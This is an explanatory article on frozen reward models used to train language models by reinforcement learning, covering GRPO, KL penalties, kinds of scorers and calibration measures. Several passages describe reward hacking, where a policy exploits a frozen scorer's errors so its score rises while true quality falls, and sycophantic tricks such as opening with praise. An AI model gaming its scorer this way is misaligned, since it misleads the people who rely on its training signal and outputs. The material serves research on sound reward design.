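# Frozen Reward Models in Policy Training: How a Miscalibrated Scorer Misleads the Policy, and What Helps

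## How a frozen scorer trains a policy

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training most language models. The model writes responses to prompts, a second program scores each response, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. For some tasks, the second program is a simple check, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key. For many others, it is a neural network trained beforehand to estimate how good a response is. Researchers call this network frozen when its weights stay fixed while the language model trains, as they usually do. The language model learns only from the network's scores, so it learns from the wrong scores too.

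### One training step

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) gives a small example of this training loop. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 5,584 competition mathematics problems. At each step, they sampled eight responses to each of 32 problems. A judge model with 26 billion parameters read every response and returned a probability that its final answer was correct. The judge never saw the answer key and stayed frozen for all 100 steps, scoring 25,600 responses in total.

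Take one problem from one such step, and suppose the eight scores are these (invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic):

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score minus group mean (0.5) | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| The same, divided by the group's standard deviation (0.29) | +1.39 | +1.04 | +1.04 | +0.35 | −0.70 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.04 |

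Responses 1 to 4 scored above the group's average, so the update makes them more likely, while responses 5 to 8 scored below it and become less likely. A response's advantage sets the direction and strength of its update, and every token (word or piece of a word) in the response gets the same advantage. A correct line of algebra in response 7 therefore loses probability along with the mistake that lowered the response's score. Suppose response 3 has the wrong final answer and the judge missed it. The update still favors response 3 as strongly as response 2, because the optimizer receives only the score.

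The policy, π, is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it writes the response y with probability π(y|x). The reference policy, π₀, is the policy before reinforcement learning. The frozen scorer, or judge, is a function r(x, y) that assigns a number to a prompt and response. This number is only an estimate of the true reward, which is the quality the designer wants.

For math problems, an answer key can supply the true reward, and Agnihotri and Kapoor logged the rewards from the key on every run to check the judge. Most tasks have no answer key. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to choose the better of two summaries. These labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the human judgments used as the target were themselves somewhat inconsistent. Lambert,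 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the score a proxy reward and expects even a well-trained scorer to be at best correlated with how useful the model is to people.

### What the training maximizes

Over many steps the updates push the policy toward a high value of one quantity:

expected score − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation; many other papers write β for λ. The expected score is the average of r(x, y) over the training prompts and the current policy's responses to them. Maximizing this term alone would move the policy toward whatever the scorer rates highest.

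The other part is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each response the policy writes, we divide its probability under π by its probability under π₀ and take the logarithm. We then average these logarithms over many responses. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate.

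How much this matters depends on λ. If training has made a response 20 times more likely, the logarithm is about 3 and the penalty is about 3λ. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a λ of 0.1 for news summaries, so the penalty for such a response was about 0.3. They had scaled the scorer's output to a standard deviation of 1. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a λ of 0.001, so the same response would have a penalty of about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a very weak restraint.

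Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the scorer was trained on. Both help, but the formula does not include the true reward. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that the penalty limits drift but does not repair a scorer that is out of date or open to exploitation.

Many recent runs omit the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains why this is common when the scorer is a fixed rule, such as a check against an answer key. A learned scorer is accurate mainly on responses like those in its training data, so the policy has to stay close to them, whereas a rule works the same on any response. Omitting the penalty also saves the memory and computation used by the reference policy, π₀. Memory decided the matter for *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a science-reasoning model whose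 developers could not fit both policies on their two processors.

The argument about fixed rules applies to only some of the runs that omit the KL penalty. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained with no effective KL penalty even though their scorers were language models grading medical, legal and financial answers. Such graders can be right about one style of answer and wrong about another, so their accuracy still depends on how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

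### From scores to advantages

The table above follows a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each response i in a group,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the score, r̄ the group's mean score and s the group's standard deviation. This is the bottom row of the table. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed, skips the division and uses the row above it. Agnihotri and Kapoor used the variant. In both versions a group of eight identical scores gives eight advantages of zero, and the policy learns nothing about the task from that prompt.

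Researchers disagree about whether to divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. If scores are 0 or 1 and k of 8 responses pass, the standard deviation is √(k(8 − k))/8. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives the formula for groups of any size. With four passes, the standard deviation is 0.5, so division doubles all advantages in the group, and that of each passing response goes from 0.5 to 1. With one pass, the standard deviation is 0.33, so division roughly triples them, and that of the passing response goes from 0.875 to 2.65. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this uneven scaling as a bias because it gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

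Ge, Yin and colleagues defend the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. In their analysis, the spread of scores within a group estimates how sharply the training objective curves around the current policy, so dividing by it sets a suitable step size for each prompt. Under an assumption they describe as mild, they prove that training converges faster with the division than without it. This is compatible with the case against the division, which concerns which questions end up with the most influence, not speed.

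The choice has a further effect with a learned scorer, which seldom gives exact ties. Suppose eight equally good responses score between 0.50 and 0.52. Without division, no advantage exceeds 0.02 and the policy hardly changes. With division, the advantages become about as large as those in the bottom row of the table, and the policy trains on differences that don't reflect quality. Agnihotri and Kapoor give a related reason for omitting division: their judge's probabilities then enter the update on their original scale.

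The older method is PPO, or proximal policy optimization, which both OpenAI teams used for the summarization work above. PPO also subtracts a baseline from the score, but the baseline comes from a value model, a separate network that learns to predict the score as the policy trains. In the runs by Stiennon and colleagues, the value model was as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* gives the burden of training a second model of that size as a main reason for using the group mean instead. Both methods also clip each update to limit how far the policy moves from its most recent version. Clipping is separate from the KL penalty, which is based on the policy's distance from π₀, however many steps have passed.

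### Using a scorer without training

A scorer can also improve responses without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With n = 8 and the scores in the table, the user gets response 1.

Selection of this kind still changes the distribution of responses that users see. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, computed the new distribution's KL divergence from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 1.2 for n = 8, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value they tried. The divergence grows much more slowly than the compute needed to generate the responses, which is proportional to n.

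Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived the highest expected score that any method can reach at each KL divergence from the original policy. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. Developers train anyway because best-of-n must generate n responses every time someone uses the model. Best-of-n is still a useful comparison for studying scorers because all its candidates come from an unchanged policy. Any harm therefore comes from picking responses that the scorer overrates, rather than from the policy learning to write more of them.

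### Why the scorer stays fixed

Updating a scorer takes new labels, and good labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues could not afford enough human judgments to measure how scorers fail, so they used a larger reward model in place of humans. Strong language models are cheaper than people but still costly at the volume training needs. Plesner and colleagues put the cost of grading 1,000 medical answers at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, their reference judge, and $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B. For 96,000 responses, that is about $12,800 versus $43. They used the cheap graders for training and kept the expensive ones for checking the results.

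Retraining the scorer during the run also causes practical problems, which Ziegler and colleagues described in early work at OpenAI. They first collected human labels continuously and retrained the scorer 19 times during a run. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained against a fixed scorer in 64% of comparisons. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, people liked the two about equally. The team still decided against continuous retraining. A bug in the labeling, the scorer or the policy training stopped all three, and by the time they identified a careless labeler, the scorer might already have learned from that person's answers.

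They proposed working in batches: collect labels, train the scorer, train the policy "with r frozen", then collect labels on the new policy's responses and repeat. Each frozen scorer was meant to be used for one round and then replaced with a newer one. Stiennon and colleagues adopted a version of this the following year.

A fixed scorer also gives the policy a stable target. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the problem with a changing scorer in a setting where a student model imitates a teacher and the scorer keeps learning to tell their responses apart. If the scorer trains only on the student's latest responses, its standard shifts after every update, and it can lose the ability to detect faults that the student can still produce. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a narrower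 case, in which one component of the reward depended on a numerical summary of the text. The trained policy won 90.8% of its comparisons on a standard chat benchmark when a frozen network produced that summary, and 87.1% when the changing policy produced it. This result also favors freezing, although it covers only one component of the reward and not a whole scorer.

A fixed scorer also makes scores easier to compare across training. If the average score rises from step 20 to step 80, the responses have changed, whereas with a scorer that changes during training, the rise may come from the scorer instead. Agnihotri and Kapoor could attribute differences between their runs to the choice of scorer because they held everything else constant and each scorer's settings stayed the same throughout.

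The scorer is often frozen, but not always. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 scored its own responses against written criteria during training. If the copy that did the scoring received the same updates as the policy, it was not frozen.

The scorer stays fixed while the policy changes. Its developers train and test it on responses that exist before the run begins. Agnihotri and Kapoor, for instance, adjusted their judge's probabilities on 1,024 labelled responses that other models had written. Each policy update then makes some kinds of response more common and others rarer, so after enough updates the scorer may be rating text unlike anything in its training data. Ziegler and colleagues saw this problem in 2019, and *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the models that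 judge robots' behavior, applies the point to calibration: training a policy against a verifier changes the data the verifier later receives, so its calibration at release no longer holds.

How much a frozen scorer harms the policy depends on the scorer's early training data. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested frozen reward models in small simulated environments. A frozen model was sufficient when its early training data captured the true reward, but otherwise the policy learned to exploit the model's errors and its real performance collapsed. The scores alone may not reveal this, because the average score can keep rising while the true reward falls, which is known as overoptimization.

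## Kinds of frozen scorer and how each produces its number

The same score can mean different things depending on how the frozen scorer was built. A score of 0.8 may be an estimated 80% chance that the answer is correct, or it may be a point on a scale with no fixed zero, which implies no success rate. Scorers also differ in how much computation each score takes and in whether they require a correct answer as input.

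### Scalar reward models

Stiennon and colleagues used a scalar reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. Its training data are comparisons: for each prompt x, a person reads two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into a prediction of that choice:

P(y₂ preferred over y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

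Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The person chose response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻. The loss is 0.13 if y⁺ scores two points higher than y⁻ and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so pairs scored in the wrong order have the most influence on training.

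Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, we can therefore add any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt without changing the loss:

[r(x, y₂) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₁) + C(x)] = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)

Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a physics question scores of 3 and 1. A model that adds 10 to both scores fits the training comparisons equally well, because the gap between them is the same. This added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a higher score for an answer to one question than for an answer to another doesn't show that the higher-scoring answer is better.

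This freedom does little harm to the training described above. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, removes C(x). The constant also adds the same amount to every policy's expected score, so it doesn't change which policy is best. It does matter when someone sets a single pass mark for all prompts, or combines several reward models by taking their lowest or median score. For combined models, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two scores, which pulls the pair's average toward zero. The scores then have a common zero point, but it is still relative to the pair, so two poor responses also average about zero.

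The formula gives a probability for a comparison between two responses, so applying σ to a single score does not give the chance that the response is good. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied it to single scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, and got values around 0.90 for answers that were correct only 47% of the time.

Training on preferences made the same reward model much better than a general language model with 27 billion parameters at comparing responses, but barely better at judging correctness. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs, the reward model chose the better response 95.1% of the time, against 84.8% for the general model. On PPE, which tests how well a model judges whether individual answers are correct, the reward model scored 66.8% and the general model 65.8%.

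Developers can also train a reward model on labels for individual responses, such as whether a text is toxic or whether a summary agrees with its source. Eisenstein and colleagues note that these models have no free constant, because each score has to match its own label. If the labels are 0 or 1 and the model fits them well, its output can estimate the probability that the label is 1. But someone must judge whether a single response is good, which is often harder than judging which of two is better.

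### Judges read from an answer token

A general language model can act as a scorer without training on preferences. The developer gives it the problem and the response, asks whether the final answer is correct, and offers two options, A for "correct" and B for "incorrect". Language models compute a probability for every possible next token, so a program can read the probabilities of A and B and rescale them to add up to 1. If A has a probability of 0.60 and B has 0.15, the score is 0.80.

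This takes one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network, and the model writes nothing. The score is the probability the model assigns to a letter, which may differ from the probability that the answer is correct. Training a model to predict text doesn't guarantee that 80% of the answers it scores 0.80 will be right, so developers have to check this on labelled examples.

The score also depends on the order of the options. For the same response, a judge may give "correct" a probability of 0.9 when that option comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the two probabilities, which here gives 0.75. When Agnihotri and Kapoor left out this step, the accuracy of their 27-billion-parameter judge fell by 5.4 percentage points on PPE and 8.8 on RM-Bench.

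Averaging doubles the number of passes, and even single passes add up during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor's main judge was similar in size but used a trained output layer instead of letter probabilities. It took 146 seconds of a 340-second training step to score 256 responses in both orders.

### Judges that write before scoring

Many judges write an assessment before they give a score. The assessment may be a free-form critique or a check against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response. A program then extracts a grade from the text or adds up the criteria that the response met. A response that meets six of eight equally weighted criteria scores 0.75, the share of criteria it met. This score doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that a user would find the response good.

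Because the judge's critique varies from one sample to the next, developers may sample several and average the verdicts. If six of eight critiques end in "pass", the score is again 0.75, but now it measures how consistently the judge reaches that verdict. Averaging reduces random variation but does not correct a mistake the judge makes every time. For example, if the judge accepts false claims whenever they are stated confidently, a response containing one can pass eight times out of eight.

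Some judges compare responses instead of grading them one at a time. The judge in *MatrixReward* (2026) takes two responses and one criterion and outputs A, B or tie. A tie counts as half a win for each response. If the judge compares the pair in both orders, each response's score is the average of its two results.

The simplest score from such comparisons is the share that a response wins. If a judge compares every pair in a group, these shares always average 0.5, whether the responses are all excellent or all poor. Comparisons can therefore rank the responses without showing whether any of them is good enough. Bradley–Terry scores have the same limitation.

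Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 calls to the judge. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reduced this to 21 by running small tournaments in which only the better responses advance. Training took about 68 hours instead of 89, and the policy scored 6 points higher on a test of long-form writing than one trained with all 28 comparisons. Grading each response separately takes even fewer calls, but in this setting the grades were a worse training signal than the comparisons. The policy trained on grades averaged 39 points, against 46 for the one trained with all pairs.

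Written judgments also take longer because language models generate text one token at a time but can read a finished response in parallel. Agnihotri and Kapoor estimate that a judge writing 8 to 32 critiques per answer, each several hundred tokens long, would need 10 to 100 times more token-by-token generation.

### Scores for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, so training can treat a correct step and a later mistake differently.

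The labels for these models come either from people, who mark each step as right or wrong, or from a program. The program stops a solution after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and records the fraction of attempts that reach the correct final answer. If three of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.375.

A scorer trained on human labels estimates whether a step is valid, while one trained on completions estimates the chance of success after that step. That chance also depends on the model that wrote the completions. A strong model may correct an earlier mistake, so a wrong step can get a high label.

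If the training method needs one reward per response, the developer also has to combine the step scores. Four step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.75, a minimum of 0.40 and a product of about 0.26. The product is the probability that the whole solution is right if each score is the probability that its step is right given that all earlier steps are right. The mean has no such interpretation, and a policy could raise it by adding easy steps around a serious mistake.

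Agnihotri and Kapoor avoided separate step scores by asking a judge where the first error was. The judge spreads its probability over "no error" and each of the n steps, and the reward is the expected share of the solution that comes before the error:

progress = q(none) + Σ q(step k) × (k − 1)/n

For a four-step solution, suppose the judge gives 0.2 to "no error", 0.6 to step 3 and 0.2 to step 4. Progress is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 2/4 + 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.65.

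To test whether the judge was flagging real errors, the experimenters had the policy restart each of 800 failed solutions four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. The policy reached the right answer in 13.3% of restarts from before the step and 6.9% from after it. With randomly chosen steps, the figures were 9.1% before and 9.7% after, so the flagged steps contained something harmful.

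The judge also did better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a dedicated process reward model, at finding the first error in 3,400 human-labelled solutions. The judge wasn't trained on step labels, but it was almost four times as large, so the result doesn't show that step labels are unnecessary. On problems that the policy usually failed, adding step scoring to the answer key increased the time per training step from about four minutes to eight.

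### Verifiers that use a reference answer

A scorer that can see a correct answer only has to decide whether a response agrees with it, which is easier than solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, divide such verifiers by how they check a response. Answer checkers apply fixed rules to the final answer, and execution-based checkers run a program's tests or check a formal proof. Model-based verifiers use a language model to compare the response with the reference.

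The language model handles cases that rules miss. A simple text comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and no short list of rules covers all the ways to phrase a medical diagnosis. Developers can prompt a general model to make the comparison, or train a smaller one on examples of matching and non-matching answers.

The verifier usually outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, though a developer can also read the probability of the "yes" token, as with the judges above. Either way, the number measures agreement with the reference, which differs from correctness if the reference is wrong or gives only one of several good answers. Gupta and Joshi add that if the designer wanted sound reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is also a verifier error.

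The reference can be a set of documents instead of an answer. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge trained to find sentences that make factual claims unsupported by the supplied documents. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this judge as a reward model for faithfulness when training its language model Kimi K2. The judge can work on questions with no answer key, but it can't detect an error in the documents.

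### Small heads and reused critics

Training a large scorer is expensive, but developers can avoid most of the cost by reusing an existing network. One way is to keep a language model's weights fixed and train only a small output layer, called a head, on its internal representations.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, did this for models that describe images. Their head computes a weighted sum of the model's internal state, averaged over the response, using learned weights. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the head has only 2,048 weights. They trained it with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss, using captions from the web as the preferred responses and altered copies as the rejected ones, so no one had to label preferences. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" became "two brown horses beside a blue fence".

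On a 32-billion-parameter model, the head beat OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o by 6.6 points on one benchmark of image-and-text judgments. On another benchmark, the same model scored 59.9 with the head and 64.6 when it wrote out its judgments. The head gives up some accuracy but uses much less compute, because it needs only one pass per response.

The choice of altered captions determines what the score means. Li and colleagues show that the head ranks responses by how little they resemble an altered caption, and that the loss does not measure how wrong a response is. The loss therefore does not train the head to score a caption with an invented animal lower than one with a single wrong color.

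Developers can also reuse PPO's value model (the critic) as the frozen scorer. It can predict the final reward even from a partly written response. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal prediction is the probability that the response will end up correct. Developers normally discard the critic after training. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) froze one and used it as the reward for further training on mathematics.

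Given one correct and one incorrect response, the critic scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time, partly because it recognized which problems were easy. This fell to about 84% when both responses were to the same problem, which is the more relevant comparison for GRPO.

The critic's raw output was still not a usable probability. Across nine saved versions, the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect responses ranged from 0.46 to 1.08, and no probability can be above 1. The team therefore used 512 labelled responses to correct the output for response length and convert it to 0 or 1.

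The critic needs no additional pass because PPO already runs it. It also needs no reference answers during the new run, although its earlier training used about 560,000 responses that a checker had marked against an answer key.

### Cost, references and probabilities compared

| Scorer | Work per score | Reference answer during the run | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One pass | No | Preference relative to other responses to the same prompt |
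| Judge read from an answer token | One pass for each option order | No | Probability of an answer letter |
| Judge that writes a critique or rubric | Hundreds of generated tokens, times the number of samples | Optional | Grade, share of criteria met, or share of verdicts |
| Judge that compares responses | 28 comparisons for all pairs in a group of eight | Optional | Standing within the group |
| Process reward model | One pass per solution or per step | No | Validity of a step, or chance of success after it |
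| Trained verifier | One pass or a written verdict | Yes | Agreement with the reference |
| Small head on a frozen model | One pass | No | Depends on the head's training data |
| Frozen critic | No extra pass with PPO | No, but its earlier training used them | Estimated chance of success |

Answer-token judges, trained verifiers, critics and some process reward models can produce numbers that look like probabilities of success. Converting the other scorers' outputs to probabilities requires labelled outcomes. A scorer can be useful without this conversion, because if it ranks the better responses in each group highest, GRPO raises their probability whatever the scale of the scores.

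### What large laboratories use

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for this generation. It uses rules and test cases where answers are easy to check, and a judge guided by rubrics for other tasks. The policy itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its answers, so this scorer is not frozen. DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust and says it needs few human annotations.

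Kimi K2 also judges its own responses. Its critic (a judge, not a PPO value model) compares responses in pairs against several rubrics. Some rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity, and others target known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question. The developers first trained the critic on preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They expected this to improve its judgment on tasks without such answers, which would require skill at judging mathematics, for example, to carry over to judging creative writing.

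Moonshot AI released a successor, *Kimi K3*, in July 2026. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that its judge writes a rubric and ranks the candidates through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Other developers use similar methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5 and Qwen3 alongside Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that companies often document these practices only partially.

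According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, none of the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 states whether the judge's scores are calibrated. The Kimi K2 report mentions "calibrated uncertainty" as future work, but this refers to the policy's answers rather than to how often the critic picks the better response. K2's rubrics penalize hedging and favor direct answers, so the policy may learn to sound more certain than it should. The developers hope to handle cautious answers better in later versions.

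## What it means for a scorer to be calibrated

A scorer is calibrated if its scores match how often the responses turn out to be good. For example, about 80% of the responses it scores 0.8 should be good. Calibration is a property of groups of responses, so a single bad response with a score of 0.8 doesn't count against the scorer, because about one in five responses with that score should be bad.

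### Single responses and pairs

For single responses, the definition is

P(good | score = s) = s, for every score s

Roitman (2026) explains in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that we can check a scorer's calibration by gathering all the responses with the same score and counting the good ones. The scorer is overconfident if only 60% of the responses it scores 0.9 are good, and underconfident if 90% of the responses it scores 0.6 are good. A scorer can be overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

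"Good" needs a fixed meaning, such as "the final answer matches the answer key". The same scores may be calibrated for one meaning and not for another.

A scalar reward model predicts comparisons, so it is natural to define its calibration on pairs of responses. The model is calibrated if people prefer y₂ to y₁ in 88% of the pairs where the Bradley–Terry formula gives that preference a probability of 88%, and the same holds for every other predicted probability.

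The order of the two responses matters when testing calibration. Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first, so in that order every outcome would count as a success. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, solves this by including each pair again in reverse order with the opposite label. A prediction of 88% is then also tested as a prediction of 12%.

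A reward model can be calibrated on pairs and badly miscalibrated on single responses. Suppose it scores two answers to each of 100 physics questions, always giving one answer a 3 and the other a 1. It predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and they do so for 88 of the questions. But the questions are very hard, and only 10 of the 200 answers are correct. Applying the logistic function σ to each score gives 0.95 and 0.73. If these were the probabilities that the answers are correct, we would expect about 168 correct answers.

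A model can be calibrated on pairs but miscalibrated on larger groups, as Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. In one of their examples, all six orderings of three items A, B and C are equally likely. A model assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of the orderings A-B-C and C-B-A, and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but it gives B a 1/6 chance of coming first when the true chance is 1/3. Best-of-n selection depends on which response comes first, so a developer who wants to know how often it selects the best response has to test that directly.

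### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose a scorer rates 100 answers. It gives 60 of them a score of 0.9, but only 42 of those (70%) are right, so it is overconfident on that group. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.3, and 12 of those (30%) are right, so it is calibrated on that group.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages these gaps. We sort the responses into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and compute

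ECE = Σ (share of responses in the bin) × |average score − share that are good|

Here that is 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.4 × |0.3 − 0.3| = 0.12.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common form for yes-or-no outcomes, it is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

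| Group | Answers | Squared difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.9, right | 42 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Scored 0.9, wrong | 18 | 0.81 | 14.58 |
| Scored 0.3, right | 12 | 0.49 | 5.88 |
| Scored 0.3, wrong | 28 | 0.09 | 2.52 |

The total is 23.4, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.234, where lower is better. For a group of answers that are right 70% of the time, a score of 0.9 or 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while a score of 0.7 gives 0.21. The true rate always gives the lowest expected squared error, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

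AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 54 right and 46 wrong answers form 2,484 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 1,176 pairs, ties in 1,092 and scores lower in 216. The AUROC is therefore (1,176 + 1,092/2)/2,484, or 0.69. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

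The table compares this scorer with three others on the same 100 answers. The last column shows how often each scorer is right if it accepts every answer that scores above 0.5 and rejects the rest.

| Scorer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.234 | 0.69 | 70% |
| Corrected: 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.69 | 70% |
| Constant: 0.54 for every answer | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 | 54% |
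| 0.9 for every right answer, 0.8 for every wrong one | 0.42 | 0.300 | 1.00 | 54% |

Lowering 0.9 to 0.7 removes the calibration error without changing the order of the answers. A Platt fit makes this kind of correction. The constant scorer is also calibrated, because 54% of all the answers are right, but it gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The last scorer has the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, although it ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

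Accuracy depends on the cutoff as well as on the scores. If the cutoff is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the original scorer's accuracy stays at 70%, but the corrected scorer rejects everything and its accuracy falls to 46%, even though its ranking and probabilities have not changed.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and the scorer's ability to separate good responses from bad ones. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives the decomposition:

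Brier score = variance of the outcomes − sharpness + calibration error

Sharpness is the variance of the success rates across the groups that the scorer distinguishes, and the calibration error in this formula is the average squared gap. For the original scorer, the variance of the outcomes is 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248. The groups' success rates, 70% and 30%, lie 16 and 24 points from the overall 54%, so sharpness is 0.6 × 0.16² + 0.4 × 0.24² = 0.038. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024. The Brier score is therefore 0.248 − 0.038 + 0.024 = 0.234. The correction removes the calibration error. The constant scorer has no calibration error and no sharpness, so its Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes.

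The two qualities can also conflict. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that more informative predictions are harder to keep calibrated. A scorer that gives cautious scores near the average will seldom be far off.

### What a low ECE can hide

Two scorers with the same ECE can differ greatly in quality. Agnihotri and Kapoor corrected the probabilities of several scorers using 100 labelled answers and tested them on held-out answers from PPE. Their main judge had an ECE of 0.058, and the judge that reads letter probabilities had 0.059. But the main judge had an AUROC of 0.81 and a Brier score of 0.184, while the other judge had 0.71 and 0.222. Agnihotri and Kapoor reported ECE throughout but based their comparisons on the Brier score and log loss, a similar measure. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language-model judges, also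 reports ranking, proper scores and calibration separately.

Because ECE is an average, it can also hide a large error on rare responses. Suppose a scorer is perfectly calibrated on 980 of 1,000 answers and gives the other 20 a score of 0.95, although only one of them is right. The gap on those 20 is 0.9, but they make up 2% of the answers, so they add only 0.018 to the ECE. A user who sees a random sample of answers would seldom notice the error. It can matter much more in policy training, which makes high-scoring answers like these more common.

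Agnihotri and Kapoor's main judge shows the effect on a smaller scale. Before any correction, its ECE was similar on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark (0.096), and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.118). Yet of the answers it scored above 0.9, 94% were right on MMLU-Pro and 76% on GPQA. Only 49 of the 1,024 GPQA answers scored that high, so the shortfall added about 0.01 to the ECE. With so few answers, the 76% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. On programming problems, the same judge scored 487 answers above 0.9 and 74% were right, so its overconfidence there was both clear and common.

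Some researchers therefore also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. It detects rare errors that ECE averages away, but a bin with few responses can show a large gap by chance.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. For example, a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 might hold ten answers scored 0.81, all of them right, and ten scored 0.89, seven of them right. The average score and the share of right answers are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the scores in each group are off by 0.19.

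Narrower bins solve that problem, but they don't help when different kinds of response get exactly the same score. In the corrected example above, 60 answers scored 0.7 and 42 of them were right. Suppose 30 of these are short and all right, and the other 30 are long, with 12 right. The 0.7 score is calibrated for the 60 answers together, but it is 0.3 too low for the short ones and 0.3 too high for the long ones. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) makes the same point with coins: a prediction of 50% heads is calibrated if the coin is fair, and also if the predictor can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases.

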